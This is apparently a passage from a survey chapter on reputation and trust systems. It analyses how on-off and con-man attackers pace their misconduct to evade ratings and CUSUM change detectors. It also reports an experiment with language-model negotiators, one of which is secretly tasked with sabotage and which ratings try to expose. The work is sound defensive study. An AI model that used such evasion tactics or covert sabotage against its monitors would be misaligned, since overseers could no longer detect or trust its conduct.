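In the last section's simple count of bad acts, an attacker did better by staying just above the threshold than by alternating between good and bad conduct. That count relied on a fixed threshold and on observers catching every bad act. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, drop both assumptions and reach much the same result for a seller who updates his plans as his score changes.

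In the model, a seller offers refurbished phones. Each phone is good with probability p and otherwise a lemon, and only the seller knows which. If he admits that a phone is a lemon, he loses the sale, but his score moves toward 1 by a moving-average step with speed ρ. If he calls a lemon good and someone finds out, his score moves toward 0 by the same rule. The score stays the same if nobody finds out or the phone is good. Each time, a new buyer treats the score as the probability that the seller would admit to a lemon. A larger share of buyers accept a favourable claim when the score is higher.

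For every score r there is exactly one rate of lying that keeps the score still on average. Call the sales rate at that balance v(r). Lying more than this brings in extra sales and pulls the score down, and both effects are proportional to the extra lying. Arcaklioglu and Eksin can therefore write the seller's expected sales in any period as

expected sales = v(r) − c(r) × (expected change in score)/ρ

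with c(r) = q(r)/(1 − (1 − γ)r), where q(r) is the share of buyers who accept a favourable claim and γ is the probability that someone detects a lie. The function c(r) acts as a price at which the seller buys and sells credibility, and it depends only on the current score. A seller who builds up his score and then runs it down to where it started has bought and sold each bit of credibility at the same price. In the limit of slow updating those terms cancel, and his average sales equal an average of v(r) over the scores he passed through. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so he does at least as well by finding the best score and staying there.

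The best score is 0.769 under their standard settings (30% good phones, 30% of lies detected, and buyers who lose as much from a lemon as they gain from a good phone), and it yields 0.4225 sales per period. By their formula, a seller who cycles between 0.5 and 0.95 makes about 0.404, which is 4% less than if he stayed at the best score.

The simplest way for a seller to hold his score steady is a cutoff rule. He is honest about every lemon while his score is below the cutoff and lies about every lemon while it is above. Once the score reaches the cutoff, it hovers as before, staying within a band of width ρ around the cutoff.

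The cancellation is exact only when the score adjusts slowly. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that, at a given speed ρ, no policy can beat the best v(r) by more than a constant times ρ. With their standard settings the constant is about 7.8, so at ρ = 0.05 the theorem allows a gain of up to 0.39 on top of 0.4225, which would nearly double the seller's sales. The theorem alone therefore rules out very little at practical speeds. Their numerical work is more convincing. They computed the best possible policy directly at ρ = 0.05 for a range of buyers, and it beat the simple cutoff rule by no more than 0.0005 sales per period, which is within their simulation error.

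*Maintaining vs. Milking Good Reputation When Customer Feedback Is Inaccurate* (Mir Djawadi, Fahr and colleagues, 2018) reaches a related conclusion. As Arcaklioglu and Eksin describe it, a provider with noisy ratings either maintains a good reputation or never builds one.

All this applies to a seller who cares about his average sales over an unlimited future. A seller who starts with a score of 0.95 can still run it down once, which gains him about seven extra sales at ρ = 0.05. An impatient seller would value those sales more than the theorem allows for.

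### Lies that never reach the record

A steady score of 0.769 sounds respectable, but the seller who holds it lies about half his lemons. His score is too high because undetected lies leave no trace. If he lies at a constant rate u, his score settles at

r = (1 − u)/(1 − u + γu)

With u = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 this is 0.5/0.65, or 0.769, although his true rate of honesty is 0.5. The update speed doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer memory would make the score steadier but wouldn't change the inflated level at which it settles.

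Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that the seller gains from managing his score only because of this inflation. They compare these buyers with a second group who know γ and correct for the missing lies. With the second group, the seller's best plan in the slow limit is to be always honest or always dishonest, depending on how much buyers mind a lemon, and no intermediate score earns more. At the standard settings, he makes 0.300 sales per period from the buyers who correct the score and 0.4225 from those who don't, or 41% more.

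The gain falls as people detect more lies, from 0.253 sales per period when they detect one in ten to 0.123 at three in ten, 0.020 at eight in ten and zero when they detect every lie. A market operator with a fixed budget would therefore probably get more from inspections and from making complaints easier than from tuning ρ. Telling buyers what share of lies goes undetected would also help, if someone could estimate it.

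In a variant where only a buyer can discover a lie, the seller earns between 7% and 14% more, because unsold lemons are never discovered. A single score is still the best plan in this variant.

### When cycles do pay

The cancellation holds only if changing course carries no penalty and credibility is always worth the same. Arcaklioglu and Eksin relax each condition in simulations.

First they charged the seller a fixed cost whenever he switched between honesty and lying. At 0.005 sales per switch, a cutoff rule was still the best plan they tested, even though it makes him switch constantly. At 0.01 he did better by letting the score drift through a band 0.05 wide before switching, and at 0.02 or more he chose the widest band they allowed, 0.10. But a seller who lies about half his lemons, chosen at random, holds the same score without changing mode, so he avoids the cost. Switching costs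 therefore seem likely to produce cycles mainly where honesty and fraud need different arrangements, such as different suppliers or staff.

Seasonal demand gives a more robust reason. If sales are worth more in December, credibility is worth more in November than in January, and a seller can gain by building it up as demand rises and exploiting it at the peak. In the simulations, demand varied by up to 50% above and below its average, and ρ was 0.05. A seller who timed his cutoff to the season gained 5.4% when the season lasted 200 periods, 1.3% when it lasted 400, and almost nothing when it lasted 1,000. His score peaked a quarter of a season before demand did.

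Memory length does matter here. In the slow-updating model, the length of a season matters only relative to 1/ρ, so a 1,000-period season at ρ = 0.01 should affect the seller much like a 200-period season at ρ = 0.05. Slower updating would then give the seller a gain of around 5% that faster updating had nearly eliminated, because the seller's off-season honesty would still count towards its rating at the peak.

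### Buyers who reason about the record

Other theorists have found cycles even when buyers are fully rational. In *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (2014), Liu and Skrzypacz model buyers who see only a seller's recent record. In outline, a seller who behaves well for the full length of the record clears his earlier frauds from it, and buyers can't tell him from a seller who has always been honest. They know this, and they trust him as far as the odds justify. An opportunist can therefore restore a clean record, exploit the trust it brings and start again.

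Arcaklioglu and Eksin trace the difference to the source of the incentive. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, the cycles come from what buyers infer about the seller. In their own model, buyers infer nothing beyond the displayed number, and the seller's gains from lying are proportional to how often he lies. They assume this behaviour rather than derive it from a theory of rational choice, and point to evidence that ratings on real platforms are inflated. A shopper who glances at a star average probably resembles their buyer more than Liu and Skrzypacz's, but a professional purchaser who reads the dates on the complaints may not.

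In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) give a reason to doubt that markets should keep full records. They study a long-lived player who may be committed to good conduct or may only be imitating someone who is, and whose partners see noisy results of what he does. An imitator's reputation can't last forever, because the partners eventually learn which type they face.

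A strong reputation tempts an imitator to cheat. When buyers are almost certain that he is honest, they put a single bad outcome down to accident, so an occasional fraud does little damage to his reputation. But the frauds add up in a complete record. Suppose 5% of an honest seller's deals go wrong and 10% of an imitator's do, and buyers start out 99% sure that the seller is honest. If he is an imitator and they count every deal, they will be down to even odds after about 220 deals on average. From then on he has little reputation left to protect and so less reason to behave.

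If buyers could see only the last ten deals, they would never collect enough evidence to be sure that the seller was an imitator. He could keep cheating, but he would always have a reputation to lose, which would keep him mostly honest. A full record would expose him and so remove that incentive. The designer of a rating system therefore faces a trade-off between exposing imitators and giving them a reason to behave. *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) tries to avoid this trade-off with ratings that summarise a finite history in a way that lets reputations survive.

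The result of Cripps and colleagues is less worrying for catching attackers than it sounds, because a market that can expel a seller benefits from learning his type, even if that knowledge removes his incentive to behave well. The harm falls on markets that can't replace him, such as a town with one repair shop.

### Forgetting factors in language-model negotiations

Direct tests of memory length are rare. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) includes one in an experiment with negotiating language models. Five agents bargain over five issues with four options each, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One agent has the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. The same five agents play 20 games in a row, and each carries only its private ratings of the others from one game to the next.

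In one version of the experiment, the agents use the beta estimate with forgetting. After each game, an agent reads the transcript and counts each counterpart's good and bad acts, such as a kept commitment or an unexplained reversal. The software scales the counts so that each game adds one unit of evidence, then updates the rating. The negotiations ran with β = 0.9. Sarker and colleagues later recomputed the ratings from the same evidence with other values of β. They made a similar calculation for moving averages of scores that the model itself had given each counterpart.

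The saboteur counted as detected when an honest agent rated all the other honest agents higher. The gap is the difference between the honest agents' average rating and the saboteur's. The two rules used different evidence, so only rows for the same rule are comparable.

| Rule | Saboteur detected | Honest agents rated below the saboteur | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, β = 0.5 | 86.5% | 3.9% | 0.18 |
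| Beta, β = 0.7 | 89.8% | 2.5% | 0.22 |
| Beta, β = 0.9 | 91.0% | 2.0% | 0.27 |
| Beta, β = 1.0 | 89.8% | 2.0% | 0.30 |
| Moving average, ρ = 0.5 | 85.0% | 7.1% | 0.33 |
| Moving average, ρ = 0.3 | 88.0% | 4.8% | 0.30 |
| Moving average, ρ = 0.1 | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.21 |

Very fast forgetting did worst under both rules. The other differences were small. With the beta estimate, the result fell from 91.0% at a factor of 0.9 to 89.8% with no forgetting, which is too little to show that 0.9 is the right value. The two settings don't differ much over 20 games, since a factor of 0.9 still retains the equivalent of almost nine games by the end.

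A longer memory widens the gap between agents' ratings under the beta rule and narrows it under the moving average. The beta estimate uses more evidence, so it can move further from its starting value of 0.5. A slower moving average ranks the agents more accurately, but its ratings stay closer to the starting value, which still makes up 59% of the rating after five games at ρ = 0.1. A narrow gap is enough for a system that only has to pick the worst agent, but a system that excludes agents below a fixed threshold needs a wide one.

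The saboteur's beta rating stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 for the two models that Sarker and colleagues studied most closely, while honest agents reached 0.75 to 0.80. The agents reported far less bad conduct by the saboteur than good conduct by the others, so its rating never fell far below that of a newcomer. No forgetting factor can make up for unrecorded evidence, as with the phone seller's undetected lies.

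Better detection also did little to improve the negotiations. In one comparison, the share of assessments that singled out the saboteur rose from 75.1% to 89.2%, while the agreement rate rose by 3.5 percentage points, a change that chance could easily explain. If a better forgetting factor improved detection by a point or two, the effect on agreements would be hard to notice.

A more basic limit of the experiment as a test of attacks is that Sarker and colleagues recomputed the ratings offline, so the saboteur behaved identically under all four forgetting factors. It knew that an agent whom the others saw as a constant blocker would lose influence, but it couldn't adjust its timing to a shorter memory. That adjustment could matter, because ratings recover faster when memory is shorter. By the formula, two cooperative games lift the rating of a saboteur with a long, uniformly bad record from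 0.25 to 0.63 at β = 0.5, but only from 0.08 to 0.24 at β = 0.9.

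## Updates that fall fast and rise slowly

If a rating system has a short memory, a saboteur can win back much of its rating in two cooperative games. A long memory protects an agent that has just turned bad. The most common solution combines the two, so that a rating drops quickly after misconduct and climbs back slowly. This works well against long bursts of bad acts but less well against bad acts that an attacker spaces out, and it can exclude honest agents that sometimes fail.

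### Forgetting that depends on the rating

Sun and colleagues make the forgetting factor β depend on the agent's current rating p. One version sets β = 1 − p, so the system quickly forgets the record of an agent it trusts and slowly forgets the record of one it distrusts. The other sets β to 0.01 while the rating is at least 0.5 and to 0.99 while it is lower. When they applied both versions to the agent in their four-stage example, the rating fell as soon as the agent turned bad and recovered only after many good acts.

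If the two-valued version forgets once per act, the rating stands at 0.67 after a long run of good acts. β is 0.01 when the first bad act arrives, so the system forgets nearly all of the good record and the rating falls to 0.34. From then on β is 0.99, and the bad acts accumulate because the system forgets them slowly. After 100 bad acts, the agent needs 49 good ones to get back to 0.5, compared with seven at a fixed β of 0.9. If forgetting continues during a pause, 50 idle steps raise the rating only from 0.015 to 0.025, whereas the same pause at β = 0.9 brought it almost back to a newcomer's level.

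An attacker that strictly alternates between good and bad acts avoids all this. Its first bad act lowers the rating to 0.34, and the next good act returns it to 0.50, because the record then holds about one act of each kind. The system trusts the agent again and sets β back to 0.01, so earlier acts carry almost no weight when the next bad act is counted. The agent misbehaves in half its acts and has a newcomer's rating before each bad one. With β = 1 − p the result is much the same, and the rating swings between about 0.40 and 0.57.

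The attacker needs a partner for the good act while its rating is 0.34. It wouldn't find one in a market with a threshold of 0.5, but it might in a wireless network, because neighbours can watch a node relay other people's traffic.

The switch between the two values also ends long punishments abruptly. Once the agent with 100 bad acts has climbed past 0.5, its next good act shrinks the whole record a hundredfold, and the rating jumps to 0.63. That is close to the maximum, which is 0.67 under such fast forgetting and 0.71 with β = 1 − p, so a threshold of 0.8 would exclude everyone.

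### The price of a fast fall

A moving average with two fixed speeds doesn't have this weakness. Let a good act close a fraction a of the gap between the rating and 1, and let a bad act remove a fraction b of the rating:

good act: r ← r + a(1 − r)
bad act: r ← r − br

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, an agent that alternates ends up with a rating of about 0.09.

In *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks*, Kang and Wu (2014) call a system resistant to on-off attacks if a run of bad acts lowers the rating more than an equal run of good acts would raise it. This requirement is weak, because an ordinary moving average already meets it at a rating of 0.8 and still tolerates 20% bad acts. The ratio of b to a determines how much misconduct the system tolerates.

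Suppose an agent's acts are bad a share f of the time. Its rating settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

(1 − f) · a(1 − r) = f · br

Rearranged, this gives

r/(1 − r) = (a/b) · (1 − f)/f

The agent's odds of behaving well are (1 − f)/f, and the odds implied by its rating are r/(1 − r). If ratings fall ten times as fast as they rise, the implied odds are a tenth of the real ones.

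An attacker that wants to hold a rating of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1, must behave well 40 times for every bad act. It can misbehave in one act out of 41, or 2.4%, instead of 20%. If it never lets the rating dip below 0.8, even just after a bad act, it can misbehave in only one act out of 60.

An honest agent whose acts go wrong by accident 5% of the time has real odds of acting well of 19 to 1. The rating's odds are only 1.9 to 1, so its rating settles near 0.66, well below the threshold. The table shows how the average rating depends on the error rate and on the ratio of the two speeds.

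| Share of acts that go wrong | Equal speeds | Falls 3 times as fast | Falls 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Largest share of bad acts that holds a rating of 0.8 | 20% | 7.7% | 2.4% |

A ratio of 3 looks like a reasonable compromise when honest agents fail about 5% of the time. They average 0.86, and the attacker's allowance drops from 20% to 7.7%. A ratio of 10 suits a system whose honest agents fail in 1% of acts or fewer. A designer therefore has to know how often honest agents fail before choosing the speeds, and in a wireless network that rate can change with the weather.

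A designer could get the same strictness from equal speeds by raising the threshold. With ρ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.976, an ordinary moving average also tolerates 2.4% bad acts, also drops an agent with a perfect rating on its third bad act in a row, and also shuts out the honest agent that fails 5% of the time. The difference is in how long it takes to get in. A newcomer that starts at 0.5 needs 92 good acts to reach 0.8 under the unequal speeds, and 301 to reach 0.976 under the equal ones. So the real advantage of a fast fall and a slow rise is that newcomers can meet a strict standard sooner. (A fast fall also makes a false complaint more damaging.)

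### The con-man attack

An attacker who knows how fast trust falls and rises can work out how many good acts make up for a bad one, and then perform them. Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (2009), call this the con-man attack. The agent performs n good acts, cheats once, and repeats the cycle for as long as it likes. Their example is a seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and keeps a rating above 90%.

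They tested the attack on a rule that Yu and Singh published in 2000, in which ratings run from −1 to 1 and newcomers start at 0. With the test's settings, when a rating is 0.5 or more, a good act closes 5% of the gap between the rating and 1, and a bad act doubles the gap. It therefore takes thirteen or fourteen good acts to make up for one bad act. In simulations of 400 acts, con-men who cheated after every 20, 30 or 40 good acts ended up trusted, but those who cheated after every 5 or 10 did not.

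Salehi-Abari and White prove in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* (2010) that, under the Yu and Singh rule, the number of good acts a con-man needs to make up for each bad one depends only on the two weights. It stays the same from one cycle to the next, whatever positive rating he wants to keep. Under the plain beta estimate, the number is r/(1 − r), where r is the rating he wants to keep.

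The con-man did even better against Regret and FIRE, two systems that rate software agents and give recent acts more weight. Regret's ratings settled at 0.66, 0.81, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95 for con-men who cheated after every 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 good acts. FIRE's ratings rose and fell with each cycle, but never fell below 0.67 for con-men who did at least 10 good acts before each cheat.

On a scale from 0 to 1, Regret's ratings of the con-men run from 0.83 to 0.98, almost exactly the share of good acts in each con-man's record. Salehi-Abari and White treat these figures as failures, but they are accurate estimates of the con-men's conduct. Whether it was wrong to trust the con-men depends on whether buyers can accept one failure in 21, and on whether the failures fall on the most expensive deals.

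### A penalty that grows with each offence

Salehi-Abari and White's remedy is to raise the price after every bad act. Write u for the weight of a good act, which starts at u₀ = 0.05, and v for the weight of a bad one, which starts at 0.5. Their rule changes both weights as it goes along:

after a bad act: u ← u(1 − v) and v ← v + (|r|/e)(1 − v)
after a good act: u ← u + (1 − v)(u₀ − u)

Here e is the constant 2.718. A bad act makes later good acts count for less and later bad acts count for more. Good acts gradually restore u, but nothing restores v.

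In the same simulations, all five con-men ended up with low ratings. The longer a con-man waited between frauds, the longer this took. Salehi-Abari and White also tried four pairs of starting weights for the con-man who cheated after every 20 good acts. After 400 acts, u was 0.00005 or less and v was about 0.999 or more in every case, so the starting values made little difference.

The 2010 analysis proves that the number of good acts needed to make up for a bad one rises with every cycle, so no fixed number n is enough indefinitely. The proof leaves out the recovery of u during good behaviour, so its rule is harsher than the simulated one. The conclusion probably still holds, because v still only increases.

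All of these tests run the rule against a con-man, and none includes an honest agent that sometimes fails. Yet a con-man who cheats after every 20 good acts behaves badly 4.8% of the time, almost as often as an honest agent with a 5% error rate. The formulas imply that with such a record, the rating turns negative and stays negative after four to eight failures, depending on whether the rating or the weights are updated first. The honest agent would therefore be excluded within about 170 acts. A lower error rate would only delay this, because every failure has a permanent effect on v.

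*On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* proposes a similar penalty, which depends on each node's history of misbehaviour. A sensor with a poor radio link would presumably build up such a history too.

### Penalising swings instead of failures

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), take a different approach for peer-to-peer networks, which is to penalise changes in conduct. The system divides time into intervals. R is the average of the reports about a node in the current interval, and H is an average over a fixed number of earlier ones. The rating combines the two with a term for the change between them. In one of their experiments it was

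rating = 0.2R + 0.8H + g(R − H)

where g was 0.05 if the node's conduct had improved and 0.2 if it had got worse. A node with a perfect history that turns completely bad drops to 0.6 in the first interval. A node with a completely bad history that turns good rises to only 0.25.

(Srivatsa and colleagues recommend making g for a fall larger than the weight on history. That would give the first of these nodes a rating below zero, and their own experiments use a much smaller value.)

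H also has a pessimistic version, the harmonic mean, which gives the worst intervals the most weight. For nine intervals at 1.0 and one at 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.91 and the harmonic mean is 0.53.

To compare systems, Srivatsa and colleagues define the attacker's cost as the long-run average of its actual conduct minus its rating. The difference is positive while the agent behaves better than its rating, as it must to rebuild trust, and negative while it exploits a rating it no longer deserves. For an ordinary moving average, the long-run cost is always zero, by the same cancellation that removed the update speed from the limit on bad acts. In their simulations of a system that didn't adapt to changes, the cost was likewise close to zero for every history length and attack rhythm they tried.

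Under their own rule, the cost rose as the history got longer. For attackers that switched between good and bad conduct every ten time units, the costs with histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. The run with 15 intervals also gave history more weight, so length may not explain the whole increase. They report only relative costs, so it is hard to tell how much an attacker really lost. If H is an ordinary average, the change term can pull a node's average rating at most 0.075 below its average conduct.

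Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the history length would alternate good and bad spells of that length, because the system keeps no older records. By their formula, switching more slowly would burden the attacker even less. With a history of five intervals and an ordinary average, alternating ten good intervals with ten bad ones imposes half the burden per interval of alternating five with five. However, the formula assumes that others keep dealing with the node whatever its rating, and a minimum rating for dealing with it would interrupt such long bad spells.

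A longer history takes more storage, so they also tested a compressed one that keeps recent intervals in detail and averages older ones in ever larger blocks, which lets eight stored numbers cover 256 intervals. With a plain ten-interval history, a node that had behaved badly for 100 time units could restore its reputation in ten. The compressed history prevented this, but 256 good intervals still erase all record of earlier bad behaviour.

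Delay weakened the protection here as well. TrustGuard relies on a trusted third party to settle disputes about whether a transaction took place, and a node can misbehave while that party is offline. The attacker's cost fell by 10% when the offline period was 5% of the history length, and by about a third when it was 30%.

TrustGuard tested four patterns of attack: regular switching, switching at random times, random levels of conduct held for random periods, and a smooth wave. Regular switching took the attacker the least effort, and the other three took between 1.36 and 2.28 times as much. All four involve changes in conduct, but an attacker that misbehaves in exactly one act out of five in every interval has R = H = 0.8, so the change term is zero and its rating stays at 0.8. TrustGuard therefore makes it harder to alternate between good and bad conduct, but no harder to follow the better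 plan of staying just above the threshold.

It is kinder than the con-resistant rule to honest agents, for the same reason. Averaging over an interval smooths out isolated failures. If a node handles 20 transactions per interval and 5% of them go wrong, the change term lowers its average rating by only about 0.003 with a ten-interval history. (Srivatsa and colleagues defend keeping a history at all on similar grounds. They cite an earlier result by Dellarocas that the latest interval is enough, and object that it assumes error-free reports.)

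### Ways back for agents that failed by accident

Kang and Wu's own rule for video streaming is among the harshest. Peers pass small chunks of video to each other, and some send corrupted ones on purpose. With the settings in their simulations, a peer that has sent C clean chunks and P polluted ones gets the rating

rating = (1/2)^P · C/(C + 1)

Each polluted chunk halves the rating. When an attacker polluted half its chunks, its rating fell below 0.1 within ten transactions, while a rating calculated as the simple proportion of clean chunks stayed above 0.5. For an attacker that polluted 20% of its chunks, the simple proportion stayed above 0.8.

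(Kang and Wu also give a general condition under which their formula meets their definition of resistance. The last step of the proof holds only for peers that have already sent enough clean chunks. With C + 10 in place of C + 1 and the weakest penalty the condition allows, a peer with one clean chunk would gain 0.076 from another and lose only 0.008 from a polluted one. The settings in their simulations avoid this problem once a peer has sent one clean chunk.)

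Because network congestion can damage a chunk and lead the receiver to blame an innocent sender, their system lets polluted chunks fade from the record over time, though more slowly than clean ones. To keep an honest peer with a 5% loss rate near a rating of one half, polluted chunks would have to fade after about 20 transactions, so that the record holds only one polluted chunk at a time. An attacker that pollutes 5% of its chunks would benefit equally from this.

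Kang and Wu also replace the single threshold with two. Other peers always deal with a peer rated 0.9 or higher, never with one rated below 0.5, and half the time with one rated in between. In a simulation where 20% of the peers were malicious, this gave a higher data rate than a single threshold of 0.8, and the advantage grew as network conditions got worse. Kang and Wu attribute the gain to fewer innocent peers being mistaken for polluters. The middle band also gives an innocent peer whose rating has fallen the chance to perform the good acts it needs to recover, though an attacker with a middling rating gets the same chance.

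A redemption scheme lets an agent recover its rating after bad conduct. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) describes a simple one from an energy-trading system, in which an agent can regain trust by cooperating three times in a row. An honest agent with a 5% error rate has an 86% chance of doing this on its first attempt. But if three good acts always suffice, an attacker can misbehave in a quarter of its acts indefinitely.

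If a trust system lets n good acts make up for one bad one, an attacker can misbehave in one act out of every n + 1. An honest agent that fails 5% of the time performs an average of 19 good acts per failure, so it will gradually be excluded if n is greater than 19. Keeping n at 19 or below to avoid this lets an attacker misbehave in at least one act in 20, which is at least as often as the honest agent fails.

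*Predictability trust for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Chae, Dipippo and Sun, 2012) argues that existing redemption schemes can't tell temporary errors from an on-off attack. An attacker that makes its misconduct look like temporary errors therefore regains trust and can attack again. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (2015), by the same researchers, proposes a scheme meant to separate the two cases and supports it with a mathematical analysis and a simulated sensor network. How well a scheme does in such a simulation depends heavily on how closely the simulated attacker imitates honest errors.

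### Telling misconduct from accident

The severity of a failure is one clue to whether it was deliberate. Accidents happen in small and large deals alike, while an attacker prefers to cheat where it gains the most. Weighting each failure by the harm it causes therefore penalises the attacker more than an honest agent with the same number of failures. The attacker can respond by cheating only on ordinary deals, but it then gives up most of the profit, so the weighting is still useful.

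The cause of a failure would be better evidence, when someone can establish it. Lygizou and Kalles mention low batteries, faulty devices, network congestion and seasonal variation as innocent reasons why an agent's behaviour might change. Some of these leave traces that the agent doesn't control. If several neighbouring nodes lose packets in the same minute, congestion is a likely explanation, and a courier's tracking record can show that a parcel disappeared after the seller handed it over. An attacker can exploit these excuses by dropping packets only when the network is congested, but this limits when and how often it can attack.

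Honest agents can also report their own problems. In Lygizou and Kalles's model, a provider checks its performance after each task and classifies itself as a bad provider if the result is below a set level. Lygizou and Kalles assume agents are honest, so their model doesn't stop an attacker directly. But a market could borrow the idea by penalising an announced outage less than a failure without warning, since a seller who warns buyers that he can't deliver has little chance of defrauding them.

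The pattern of failures reveals only a careless attacker. After a few cycles, a statistical test for regularity would catch a con-man who always cheats after exactly 20 good acts, because accidental failures come at irregular intervals. For an honest agent with a 5% error rate, the chance that the next three failures each come after exactly 20 good acts is about six in a million.

To escape such a test, the attacker can cheat on each act with a probability of 5%. If it has no accidents of its own, its record follows the same probability distribution as the honest agent's. A formula whose only input is the sequence of good and bad acts can't distinguish the two, however fast or slowly it updates.

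But most attackers have accidents too, and these use up part of the allowance. Suppose the system tolerates 7.7% bad acts, as in the middle column of the table, and everyone's acts go wrong by accident 5% of the time. The attacker can then cheat on only about 2.8% of its deals. It can raise that share by being more careful than honest agents in its other deals, which leaves more of the allowance for fraud.

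## Gradual decline and the detection of change

If an attacker used to fail less often, comparing its recent behaviour with its past can expose it, even when its random cheating looks like honest error. A rating doesn't include that comparison, so an agent whose conduct gradually worsens can stay above the threshold for a very long time.

Suppose an agent's failure rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every 100 acts. The system uses a moving average with ρ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.8. The rating tracks the decline quite accurately, but it won't normally drop below 0.8 until the agent fails in well over 10% of its acts. That takes more than 10,000 acts and at least 500 extra failures. A longer memory makes a decline even harder to detect. After 10,000 acts with a 2% failure rate and 1,160 more at 4%, the average over the whole record has only fallen from 0.980 to 0.978.

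A threshold of 0.96 would catch the decline sooner, but it would also shut out honest agents that have always failed 5% of the time.

A change detector keeps a second number for each agent, alongside the rating, to measure the evidence that the agent's failure rate has risen above normal. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, quotes a popular book he co-wrote, which defines change detection as "the determination that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations". The detector supplements the rating, because an agent that has been bad from the start shows no change.

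### The cumulative-sum test

The standard detector is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The designer chooses a normal failure rate p₀, a worse rate p₁ to look for, and an alarm limit h. The test keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero. After each act it adds the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the result is at the worse rate than at the normal one:

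after a failure: S ← S + ln(p₁/p₀)
after a good act: S ← S + ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

If S falls below zero, the test resets it to zero. If S reaches h, the test raises an alarm.

With a normal failure rate of 2% and a worse rate of 50%, each failure adds 3.22 to the sum and each success subtracts 0.67. Five successes therefore cancel an isolated failure. If an agent fails, succeeds, fails twice, succeeds and fails again, the sum goes 3.22, 2.55, 5.76, 8.98, 8.31, 11.53. With a limit of 9.21, the sixth act triggers the alarm.

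The reset prevents an agent from saving up credit. In a test that looks for a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, normal conduct lowers the sum by 0.0063 per act on average. Without the reset, 10,000 normal acts would lower it to about −63, and the agent could then fail 4% of the time for 8,000 acts before the sum returned to zero. With the reset, a long good record gives no protection, whereas under the plain beta estimate it offsets hundreds of bad acts.

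### How long detection takes

The delay depends on how far the new conduct differs from the old. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average amount that each act adds to the sum once the agent fails at the new rate, leaving aside the resets:

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. If γ is the mean number of acts between false alarms, the classical result, which goes back to Lorden in 1971, is

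average delay ≈ ln γ / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to language models that begin to make things up, explains the formula. Each observation after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and the test must collect ln γ units before stopping to keep false alarms γ acts apart. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) accordingly sets the limit h at ln γ. This delay is for the worst case, in which the sum is at zero when the decline begins. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits Moustakides with proving in 1986 that no test with equally rare false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than Page's.

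At one false alarm per 10,000 acts, ln γ is 9.21. If an agent with a normal failure rate of 2% suddenly starts to fail half the time, D is 1.27 and the alarm comes after about 7 acts and 4 failures. If its failure rate rises only to 4%, D is 0.0079 and the alarm takes about 1,160 acts. The agent fails about 46 times in that period, 23 more than it would have at its normal rate. If every failure does the same harm, the small rise does more than six times as much extra harm before the alarm as the large one.

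Those are first-order estimates, and they are too pessimistic for small changes. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give finer formulas:

acts between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1)/D₀
average delay ≈ (e⁻ʰ + h − 1)/D

D₀ is the divergence with the two rates swapped. By these formulas, a limit of 9.21 in the test for 4% gives one false alarm in about 1.6 million acts, far fewer than the designer asked for. A limit of about 4.2 gives one false alarm in 10,000 acts, and the test then raises the alarm after about 410 acts and 8 extra failures. The table compares the two estimates.

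| New failure rate | D | Delay, first-order | Extra failures | Delay, finer formulas | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.27 | 7 acts | 3 | 6 acts | 3 |
| 10% | 0.084 | 109 | 9 | 62 | 5 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 1,160 | 23 | 410 | 8 |
| 2.5% | 0.00059 | 15,600 | 78 | 2,150 | 11 |

The first-order estimate for 2.5% can't be right, since it exceeds the average time to a false alarm. But the gradual decline does more harm than the sudden collapse under either estimate.

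An attacker who knows γ can exploit this. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) defines total harm as the size of the change times the delay, and finds that it peaks at a small change proportional to 1/√γ. In the example, total harm peaks at about 11 extra failures, when the change is close to 2.5%. A smaller change lasts longer but does less total harm before a false alarm draws attention to the agent anyway.

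Eleven extra failures is far fewer than the 500 that the rating allowed, but keeping to that limit requires tolerating fairly frequent false alarms. With 1,000 agents that each perform ten acts a day, one false alarm per 10,000 acts means one a day. If the operator makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, the first-order delay for the jump to 50% grows only from 7 acts to 11, but the harm from the attacker's best slow leak grows about tenfold because it rises with the square root of γ.

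### Which decline to look for

These figures assume that the designer knows the new failure rate, which in practice has to be guessed. If the test is tuned to 50% and the real rate is 4%, good acts cancel most failures before they add up, and by a rough count the change goes undetected for several thousand acts. The opposite mistake causes a much shorter delay. A test tuned to 4%, with the limit at 9.21, catches a jump to 50% after about 28 acts.

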